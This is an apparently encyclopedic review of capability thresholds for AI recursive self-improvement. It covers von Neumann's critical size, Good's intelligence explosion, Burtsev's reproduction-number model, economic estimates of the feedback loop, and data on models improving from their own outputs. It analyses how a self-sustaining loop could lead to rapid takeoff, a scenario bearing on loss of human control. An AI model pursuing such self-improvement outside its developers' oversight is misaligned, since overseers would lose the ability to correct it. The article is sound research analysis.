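# Capability thresholds for AI self-improvement: model scale and context length

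## The argument and its terms

A capability threshold for AI self-improvement is the level of ability an AI system must reach before its own work can make it, or its successor, more capable. Some authors tie this level to the size of the model at the system's core and the amount of text or stored memory the system can use while it works. A system that tries to improve itself before reaching the threshold makes no progress or makes itself worse. Once past the threshold, it can improve, and each improvement may help it make further ones.

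The idea is older than language models. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how machines, which usually build things simpler than themselves, could build their equals, as living things do. His answer was that there is a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Machines below that size can only build lesser machines, but a larger machine with the right arrangement can build better ones, which build better ones in turn. He never said exactly how to measure the size. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) takes his answer as its starting point.

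In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Designing machines is one such activity, so Good reasoned that this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Because his argument starts from a machine that is already superhuman at everything, it leaves open how much less capability would be enough, which is what anyone looking for a threshold needs to know.

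### Models, training and memory

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It predicts each token using its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the developer runs the model on a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

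The arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP, are the model's training compute. For the usual kind of language model a simple formula comes close:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working backwards through the model, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That makes two operations plus four. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for those $N$ counts only the part in use.)

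"Model scale" can mean parameters, training data or training compute. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the training text uses the same training compute, so a threshold in one of these measures need not be a threshold in the others. Algorithms also improve, so a given amount of compute produces more capability each year. To compare models from different years, researchers often adjust for this improvement by using "effective compute", and models with equal effective compute have roughly equal capability.

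After pre-training, fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Salvaggio credits much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to a version with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check marks the final answer right or wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise find that gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pre-training. One of these, inference-time scaling, lets a finished model use more computation on intermediate steps before it answers. Larger pre-training runs still help, but a threshold stated as a number of parameters and pre-training tokens leaves out these later gains.

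A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The information it needs about its current task (the instructions, the files, its own earlier steps) must fit in its context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. Its effective context, the length over which it uses that information reliably, is often shorter. Developers work around the limit with external memory, which consists of files, notes or summaries that the system writes and later rereads.

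The scaffold, or harness, is the program that manages such files, gives the model tools and runs it in a loop of actions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the scaffold to distinguish an agent from a model. By their definition, a model becomes an agent when a scaffold lets it act, see the result and act again until the job is done, rather than answer a single prompt and stop.

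### Four kinds of self-improvement

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complained that the papers' vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play", "self-evolve") groups very different ambitions together. Four activities need to be distinguished.

In the most modest form of self-improvement, a model drafts an answer, criticises it, and revises it. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, is the standard example. The model's parameters don't change, and the gain disappears when the session ends. Whether this makes the *system* more capable depends on whether the revising loop counts as part of it. A critic could fairly say that revising only improves the answer.

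A model can also train on its own outputs. It generates many answers to a set of problems, and the developer uses some signal to select the good ones and fine-tunes the model on them. In STaR, the model learns from its own worked reasoning. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, it also judges the answers, and in self-play it writes the problems too. The gain lasts because it is stored in the parameters, but the quality of the signal limits it, since training on bad answers mistaken for good ones reinforces the model's errors.

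Other agents rewrite their own scaffold. Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, can edit the code that runs them. Such an agent might change its instructions, add a tool, or reorganise how it stores notes. Chen and colleagues regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because the scaffold is ordinary code and text that the agent can read and edit. The changes accumulate from one session to the next, while the underlying model stays the same.

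Finally, an AI system can do the research that produces a successor. It can propose hypotheses, run experiments, find better algorithms and, at the extreme, design and train the next model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which discovers algorithms that improve the infrastructure of AI development, is an early, partial example. The gains pass from one system to another, so the "self" is looser than in the other three cases. Research is also the only one of the four that normally leads to a *larger* model. If the threshold depends on parameter count, a model below it cannot cross it by revising answers, training on its own outputs or editing its scaffold, so a person or an AI system has to build a larger one.

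Chen and colleagues classify the field differently. They group revision and scaffold-editing together, because both happen while a system is in use, and put evaluators in a separate category. An evaluator is anything that judges the quality of a candidate answer or change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater or another model. Their main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed are about bounded self-refinement.

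### What "recursive" means

Some leading developers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any use of AI to help make better models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously, according to Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times, September 2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that recursive self-improvement in the looser sense has gone on for years, since people already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

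The two senses sometimes appear within weeks of each other, applied to the same company. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used the term for AI that helps speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says the company has not reached that point. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, calls the two senses weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology serves as an input to more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped make more iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own.

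The choice of definition changes what one concludes from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, summarises the findings: Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, most of the acceleration was due to AI, and human researchers remained in control. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. If the findings are right, recursive self-improvement is well under way by the loose definition but has not begun by Anthropic's own. *Iron Makes Iron* treats the report as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

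A third definition fits the question of thresholds better than the first two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, used it to mean self-improvement that expands a system's *capacity to improve*, as opposed to its performance on some task. Zhang and colleagues present this alongside three levels of self-improvement that Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. At the lowest level, a program only alters its own code, as some computer viruses do. At the middle level, a system gets better within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. A system improves its ability to improve only at the highest level. Yudkowsky's definition requires feedback but not autonomy, so a laboratory full of people could satisfy it if each model made them better at building the next. It would exclude a fully automated laboratory whose models never got better at research.

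### The argument in five premises

No single author lays out the whole case that self-improvement waits on size and context. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. A self-improvement loop needs a system that can both propose improvements and recognise them.
2. That ability appears only above some model scale.
3. Worthwhile improvements are long tasks, and long tasks need a long effective context or a good external memory.
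4. Once a system meets both conditions, scale and context, the loop sustains itself.
5. Researchers can tell in advance, from smaller models, where the loop will start and where it will sustain itself.

This is a reconstruction, and few authors hold all five premises. Several of those who take thresholds seriously reject at least one.

Almost everyone accepts some version of premise 1. Proposing changes is easy, since even random changes will do if something reliable throws out the bad ones. Recognising which changes are improvements is harder. Chen and colleagues call every improvement loop "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment", and they rank the available signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. The main question is whether the model itself has to do the recognising. A fairly small model might run a useful loop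 if a compiler or a test suite can judge the changes, but the premise requires far more of a model that has to judge them itself. There is also the earlier problem of choosing what is worth checking, which no checker solves.

Premise 2 descends from von Neumann's idea of a critical size, but more recent work does not define the threshold by size. Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, meaning the ability of a system to simulate its own operations and aim changes at them. For this, a bare language model would need an adequate description of its own parameters and of the mechanisms that run them. They add that there is no single measure of model complexity on which to mark a threshold. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and argues that the main constraint is how many loops people can set up and check, and that the models' capability is secondary.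 Anthropic allows that more compute and data might not supply the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would need a new architecture. It considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same curve.

Premise 3 combines two claims. The first is that worthwhile improvements take a long time to make. Anthropic accordingly tracks the length of the tasks its models can complete, measured by how long the same work takes people. The second is that longer work requires a longer context. Suppose a model accepts a million tokens, and an agent reads and writes 200,000 in an hour of research. The window is full after five hours, and the agent must then drop something or write it down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a related worry in a June 2025 essay, whose subtitle calls continual learning (the ability to keep learning from one's work after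 training) "a huge bottleneck". A defender of short contexts can answer that people also forget most of what they read and keep notes, and that one agent can divide a long job among others. If notes and delegation work well enough, a long research project may not need any single long context.

Premise 4 treats the requirements listed in the first three premises as sufficient for a loop, which does not follow. It also overlooks the difference between starting a loop and sustaining one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets a separate threshold for sustaining a loop and warns that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of having crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, states the premise conditionally in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies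 superintelligence within a year. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Others point to inputs that no model can produce by reasoning alone. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Anthropic names chip fabrication, electricity grids and the links between computers as possible limits. Yet it also expects compounding acceleration even if its models never acquire good research judgement, because people could then spend their time choosing directions while the models did the rest.

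Premise 5 requires extrapolation over *scale*. Researchers would have to infer what a larger model will do from what smaller models do, before anyone has trained the larger one. This is easy to confuse with extrapolation over time, which is weaker. When Anthropic writes that AI systems could handle tasks of several weeks in 2027 "if this trend holds", it extrapolates over time, across models that differ in size, data and training method. Premise 5 is also independent of the other four, since thresholds could exist even if a developer could discover one only after training the model that crossed it. This would happen if self-improvement were an emergent ability, near zero in smaller models and then rising sharply, because the smaller models would give researchers almost nothing to extrapolate from.

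## When self-improvement starts and when it sustains itself

Premise 4, that a loop with enough scale and context sustains itself, treats two thresholds as one. A system passes the onset threshold when its attempts to improve itself start to help. It passes the self-sustaining threshold when each gain in research ability brings further gains faster than research gets harder. A system could stay between the two thresholds for years, improving itself slightly while people and new hardware account for most of the progress.

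### From critical size to returns on reinvestment

Von Neumann's remarks on critical size, which Zhang and colleagues quote, cover both thresholds without separating them. In one passage he describes only the onset, claiming that an automaton with more than a minimum number of parts can build others at least as complex as itself. In another he describes a self-sustaining process, adding that construction above the critical size, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

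Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine reaches only the onset of self-improvement. The machine has a constructor, which builds any machine from a written description; a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs the other two in order. It also carries a description of itself. The copier duplicates that description, the constructor follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to the result. The new machine can then reproduce in the same way.

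Once a machine can copy itself exactly, its offspring are as complex as it is, and improvement becomes possible. If the machine's description also covers a fourth part, beyond the constructor, copier and controller, a random change to the description of that part passes to all its descendants, and the line keeps the change if it helps. A random change to one of the other three parts can leave the offspring unable to reproduce. A machine that can't copy itself can't pass on a helpful change. But nothing in the design makes improvements come faster as they accumulate. Bacteria, for example, have met von Neumann's condition for billions of years without a runaway increase in complexity.

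Good's argument skips the same step when it goes from machines that design better machines to an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if good ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 20% better, the second designs one 10% better than itself, the third 5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever as much as 50% better than the first.

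Yudkowsky made the size of these returns the central question. In his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he split the speed of an AI's development into the number and quality of the improvements within reach, the computing power and trials available for finding them, and how efficiently the system uses those resources. An AI that improves its own design becomes more efficient and can then search better for the next improvement. In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he put the question in economic terms, asking how much more cognitive ability a system gains when it reinvests the ability it has in improving itself. He expected the returns to be high enough for a jump within weeks or hours, but he thought progress would be uneven because a system might use up one set of easy improvements before it found another.

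### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues look for von Neumann's threshold in software. They conjecture that each round of self-improvement yields a real gain only above a critical level of self-modelling, and that below it errors accumulate and performance stalls or falls. Von Neumann's machine needed a description of its structure to copy itself, whereas introspection, in their sense, gives a self-improving program a working model of how it behaves.

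Their formal tool is Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the theory of computation. Take any procedure $f$ that accepts the text of a program, always finishes, and returns the text of a program. Then there is some program $e$ that behaves exactly like $f(e)$:

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

$\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. In effect, $e$ can work on its own text without receiving it as input. The best-known example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

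Zhang and colleagues build $f$ to simulate a program for at most $T$ steps, score the run, and rewrite the program's text based on the score. (Without the limit $T$, a simulation might never finish, and the theorem would not apply.) By the theorem, some program does all this to itself. Running the rewritten program produces another, and so on. They also prove a converse, that any finite, self-contained program with complete power to direct changes to itself must contain a description of itself and something that reads the description.

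Such programs exist, and they can be small. A quine, for example, fits on one line of Python. The hard parts are scoring and rewriting, and the theorem assumes both. A program with a bad scoring rule could satisfy the formal condition and get steadily worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't guarantee rising performance. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change improves a program. Their programs avoid this problem by judging behaviour only over a limited run, which leaves open what happens after the run ends.

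The step from the theorem to language models is looser still. Zhang and colleagues review experiments on whether models know their own workings, and the results conflict. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had trained on that behaviour. Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found no such privileged access. A deployed model also has no established way to inspect or control its own weights, and could not fit them in its context window if it had. A model with 70 billion parameters has 70,000 of them for every token in a million-token window. (A compressed description might be enough, as Zhang and colleagues allow, but nobody has shown what an adequate one would contain.)

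They conclude that current models exhibit "quasi-introspection" and that the available evidence does not establish full introspection, which is a weaker claim than saying models lack it. They connect this shortfall with the early saturation of self-training, but an unreliable judge of answers would cause the same saturation even in a system that fully understood itself.

A model can also improve its successor without reaching the threshold, by writing better training code. This doesn't require it to simulate itself or read any weights. Human engineers have built language models this way, with little idea of what the individual weights do. Research on a successor therefore doesn't appear to need introspection, though complete self-modification may well need it.

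### A reproduction number for AI research

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences treats the whole research operation as the thing that improves: models, human researchers, computers and review procedures together. He asks whether a small gain in research capability reproduces itself over successive rounds of development, much as an epidemiologist asks whether each case of a disease causes more than one other. His model is

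$$\dot{x}(t) = r\,f(x(t))\,e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}$$

where $x$ is research capability, measured by how far the cost of a set of tasks has fallen on a logarithmic scale, and $\dot{x}$ is the speed at which it grows. The baseline pace $r$ reflects staff, money and computers. The factor $f(x)$ shrinks as the easier discoveries run out. The exponential is the help that AI gives to research. It depends on capability a time $\tau$ earlier, because people or machines must test an improvement, build it into a successor and put that successor to work before it can help with anything.

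Burtsev calls the rate at which $\Phi$ rises with capability the realised gain, and writes it as $\chi a$. Here $a$ is the gain that better AI could bring to research if everything it produced were put to use, and $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that survives testing, review and deployment. The hardening rate $\sigma$ is the rate at which $\ln f$ falls as capability rises. Leave the delay aside for a moment, hold $r$ constant, take logarithms of both sides and differentiate with respect to $x$:

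$$\frac{d\ln\dot{x}}{dx} = \chi a - \sigma$$

Progress speeds up as capability grows if $\chi a$ is larger than $\sigma$, and slows down if it is smaller. Their ratio is the reproduction number:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The onset threshold is where $\chi a$ first rises above zero. The self-sustaining threshold is $R = 1$, and adding the delay back does not change it. The two thresholds differ whenever research gets harder at all.

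The baseline pace $r$ has dropped out of the ratio. A laboratory that doubles $r$ by hiring people and buying chips makes progress twice as fast, but on this model its loop is no closer to sustaining itself. (More chips could still raise $R$ indirectly, for example by letting the laboratory test more of what its AI proposes.)

A loop can also pass the threshold and later fall back below it. In Burtsev's main example, the current approach to AI has a limit at $x = 1$, and $f(x) = (1-x)^2$. The hardening rate is then $2/(1-x)$, which grows without bound as $x$ approaches 1. If, for illustration, the realised gain stays at 3, then $R = 3(1-x)/2$, and with no delay the speed of progress is proportional to $(1-x)^2e^{3x}$.

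| Capability $x$ | Hardening rate | $R$ | Speed of progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.44 |

This loop starts well above the threshold, yet progress is never more than 21% faster than at the start. At $x = 0.5$ the loop no longer sustains itself, but progress is still faster than at the start. Someone watching only the speed would notice very little as $R$ fell below 1.

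Burtsev's own scenario with $a = 3$ is less favorable, because $\chi$ starts at one half and rises with capability. $R$ starts at 0.75, passes 1 at about $x = 0.11$, peaks near 1.06 and drops below 1 again at about $x = 0.30$. The self-sustaining phase therefore ends well before $x = 0.5$, where he places artificial general intelligence (broad competence across a chosen set of important tasks). The loop still shortens the time to general intelligence from 24 years to about 13. In another scenario, with $a = 0.5$, $R$ never comes near 1, but the loop still shortens the time to a later, superhuman level from 96 years to 74. These times are illustrations, not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of the gain, the shape of the frontier and the path of $\chi$ himself, as no direct measurements of them exist.

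A crossing in the upward direction is just as hard to see. Near the threshold, a small lead in capability grows at a rate of roughly

$$\lambda \approx \frac{v\sigma(R-1)}{1+v\sigma R\tau}$$

where $v$ is the current speed of progress. At $R = 1$ the rate passes smoothly through zero. With the starting values of Burtsev's reference case ($v = 1/24$ a year, $\sigma = 2$ and a delay of half a year), an $R$ of 1.1 would make a small lead grow by about 0.8% a year. No benchmark could pick that out from ordinary progress. Mistakes in the other direction are easy too, since a surge of spending can produce rapid progress with $R$ below 1. The doubled pace at Anthropic that *Iron Makes Iron* discusses is compatible with an $R$ on either side of the threshold.

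The crossing does not have to come at any particular level of capability either. Two laboratories could use the same model and have different values of $R$ because one checks and adopts the model's work quickly while the other has a backlog. A new architecture that makes new discoveries possible lowers $\sigma$ and raises $R$ immediately, before any model has become more capable. Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gets a further 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A larger model may well raise $a$ or $\chi$, so model scale matters on this account, but no parameter count could be the threshold.

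Once a loop is above the threshold, the development cycle limits its speed. The growth rate of a small lead satisfies

$$\lambda + v\sigma = v\sigma R\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

If we divide by $v\sigma$ and let research become extremely fast, the first term vanishes, which leaves $1 = R\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$, or $\lambda = \ln R/\tau$. The lead therefore grows by at most a factor of $R$ per cycle, however many researchers or copies of an AI are at work. With $R = 1.5$ and a half-year cycle, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year. Cutting the cycle to three months would raise it to about 5.

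*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that capability can approach infinity within a finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. A minimum loop time would therefore rule out this most extreme case, but growth could still be faster than exponential.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, derive a condition very close to Burtsev's and try to put numbers in it. They start from algorithmic efficiency, $A$, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability $C$. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without any added staff or compute when

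$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. In traditional industries its counterpart is well below 1, because the easy discoveries are made first. The product is the feedback loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms make AI more capable ($\varepsilon_{C,A}$) and more capable AI finds more algorithmic improvements ($\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$). Subtracting the first term from both sides leaves $1 - \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ on the right, which is the rate at which research gets harder. If capability in Burtsev's model is the logarithm of $A$ and there is no delay, this condition is the same as his $R > 1$. When the total is below 1, improvement continues at a falling percentage rate unless people keep adding staff and compute.

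To estimate the total, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors that must multiply to more than 1.

The first factor is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with better algorithms. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 goes with a gain of roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The third is how much research effort rises with capability. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

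Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points comes to 9% a point. Using 9% in the formula gives a product of about 0.56, so the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself.

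The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give a return of only 4% per point. The figure also covers only the productivity of people, who are one of several inputs to research. On the other hand, an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the return over those points would be 19%, above the 15% threshold. That threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the present loop would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going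 to internal coding agents and similar uses had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a METR note on the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Another of their caveats bears directly on model scale. They assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study they cite, found that pre-training algorithms had improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability is

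$$C = \min(A,T)\cdot T$$

and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until $A$ catches up with $T$. After that it stays at $T^2$ until someone supplies more compute, however good the new ideas are. In such a world the loop would need ever larger training runs to keep going, as well as a capable enough model to start. They also offer a more hopeful reading. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs, and a system with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ones.

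Even a loop above the threshold may stay there only briefly, because AI could speed up work on one part of training but not another. If the two parts use equal amounts of compute, making the first infinitely efficient would only halve the total, and further gains would depend on the second. More capable AI also brings in revenue that pays for more compute and data, which helps sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a fuller model but leave it out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to act more slowly.

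An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025), favours acceleration. It compares the rate of progress in AI software with the growth in the number of researchers working on it, and concludes that software has probably grown faster. That would be enough for acceleration if AI systems did the research and their useful work rose at the same rate as software efficiency. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues concerns AI that mostly assists human researchers, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Forethought's result depends on whether automation removes the other limits on research, above all the compute for experiments.

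In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) places the present loop much further from the threshold. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because every step in improving AI meets diminishing returns. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's models, working without human help, succeeded only 86% of the time even on internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. This counts against a fully autonomous loop in the near future, but it is weaker evidence about the loop's strength, because in Burtsev's model a laboratory can have a high $\chi$ with people closely involved, as long as they adopt good results efficiently.

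If Naam means the same product that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, his range is 0.1 to 0.2, compared with their 0.56. Their formula would give his range if total productivity were multiplied by about 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points, instead of by 4. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean the loop has to become roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. Most of the difference between the two estimates could therefore come from how much one trusts Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity.

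Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, extends his case to large numbers of agents working in parallel. He argues that adding agents solves many problems sooner but does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and that in some experiments the gains run out quickly. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion with an economic model in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noah Smith, an economist whose blog published Naam's posts, summarises their work in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), along with Dwarkesh Patel's reply to this line of argument.

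Patel's reply, quoted by Smith, addresses the assumptions behind estimates like Naam's more than the number itself. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming because a system can check its results and practise thousands of times, and that AI went from poor to outstanding in those fields within a few years. He reckons that an automated researcher, working faster and around the clock, would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. For self-improvement to sustain itself, the next improvement would also have to increase useful research enough to outpace the growing difficulty, and the laboratory would need the chips to test 50 times as many ideas.

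## Model size and learning from a model's own outputs

A research laboratory's loop includes people, chips and review procedures, so it is hard to tell how much model size matters. A model that trains on its own answers is a much smaller loop, and researchers can run the same procedure, with the same questions, on a small and a large model from the same family and compare the results. These experiments are the most controlled tests of premise 1 (a loop needs a system that can recognise improvements) and premise 2 (only a large enough model can do so). They concern the onset threshold and provide little evidence about the self-sustaining one, since getting better at school mathematics doesn't speed up AI research.

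### The generation-verification gap

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It then reads each answer and accepts or rejects it without seeing the solutions. If it accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, it keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the 50 answers it keeps are right. This 24-point rise in accuracy is the generation-verification gap. If the developer fine-tunes the model on those 50 answers, and the training works perfectly, the next version will get 64% right.

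Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced the measure. For a model $f$ that writes answers and a model $g$ that judges them, they define

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where $J(f)$ is the average score of $f$'s answers and $J(f_g)$ is the average after $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. In self-improvement $f$ and $g$ are the same model. When every answer is simply right or wrong, and the filter treats all questions alike, the gap depends on three numbers: the share of answers that are right, $p$; the share of right answers the judge accepts, $r$; and the share of wrong answers it accepts, $s$.

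$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(r-s)}{pr+(1-p)s}$$

The sign of the gap depends only on $r-s$. A judge that accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones keeps 20 right and 30 wrong, so 40% are right, the same share as before filtering. A judge that accepts 30% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones keeps 12 right and 48 wrong. Only 20% of these are right, so the gap is minus 20 points, and training on them would reinforce the model's mistakes.

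A model that already gets 99% right can gain at most one point, however good its judgement. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example the model gained 24 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is 0.4. (They calculate it question by question and then average, so on real data it can differ from the ratio of the two overall figures.)

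But the relative gap can rise even if the model's judgement doesn't improve. If the acceptance rates stay at 80% and 30% but the model starts at 90% right, filtering gives 96%, a gain of 6 points out of a possible 10, and the relative gap rises from 0.4 to 0.6. So this measure could grow with model size partly because larger models write better answers. However, when Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the judge's training compute for a fixed writer but shrank with the writer's training compute for a fixed judge, because better models make errors that are harder to spot.

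Fine-tuning also doesn't reproduce the filtered answers perfectly. If this lowers the average score by up to $\varepsilon$, the new model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$, so a positive gap smaller than $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee any improvement.

### How the gap changes with size

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of open models: three generations of Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi-1.5. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each once. They used base models, which are pre-trained but not fine-tuned, so that the developer's earlier rounds of self-improvement would not confuse the results. The models judged answers in several ways. In multiple-choice verification, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct". In chain-of-thought verification, the model writes a short justification and then a verdict or a mark out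 of ten. In a tournament, it compares answers in pairs until one remains.

Their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, include the following (all in percent or percentage points).

| Model | Answers right | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, marks out of ten | Relative gap, marks out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
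| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 12.2 |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, but their figures better support the claim that small models gain almost nothing. They name Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B (B stands for billions of parameters) as models whose gap is zero or negative under nearly all methods of judging. Their figures support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which had a negative gap under six of eight settings. The other two had small positive gaps under seven of eight. When the models had to justify their verdicts, all three had gaps below one point, and a modest loss in training could erase a gain that small.

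The relative gap grows much more regularly with size. When answers are scored out of ten, it rises with pre-training compute within each family, apart from a dip at 7B in Qwen-1.5. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would add about the same amount. They had at most seven models per family to fit this line, and the slope differs between families. The pattern also did not hold for some of the fine-tuned chat models they tested.

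Neither the absolute gap nor multiple-choice judging shows such a trend. Filtering by multiple-choice judging improved Qwen-1.5 7B's answers by 7.4 points but made Qwen-1.5 14B's answers worse, even though the 14B model answers more questions correctly. Someone who tested only this method on these two models would have concluded that self-improvement stops above 7 billion parameters.

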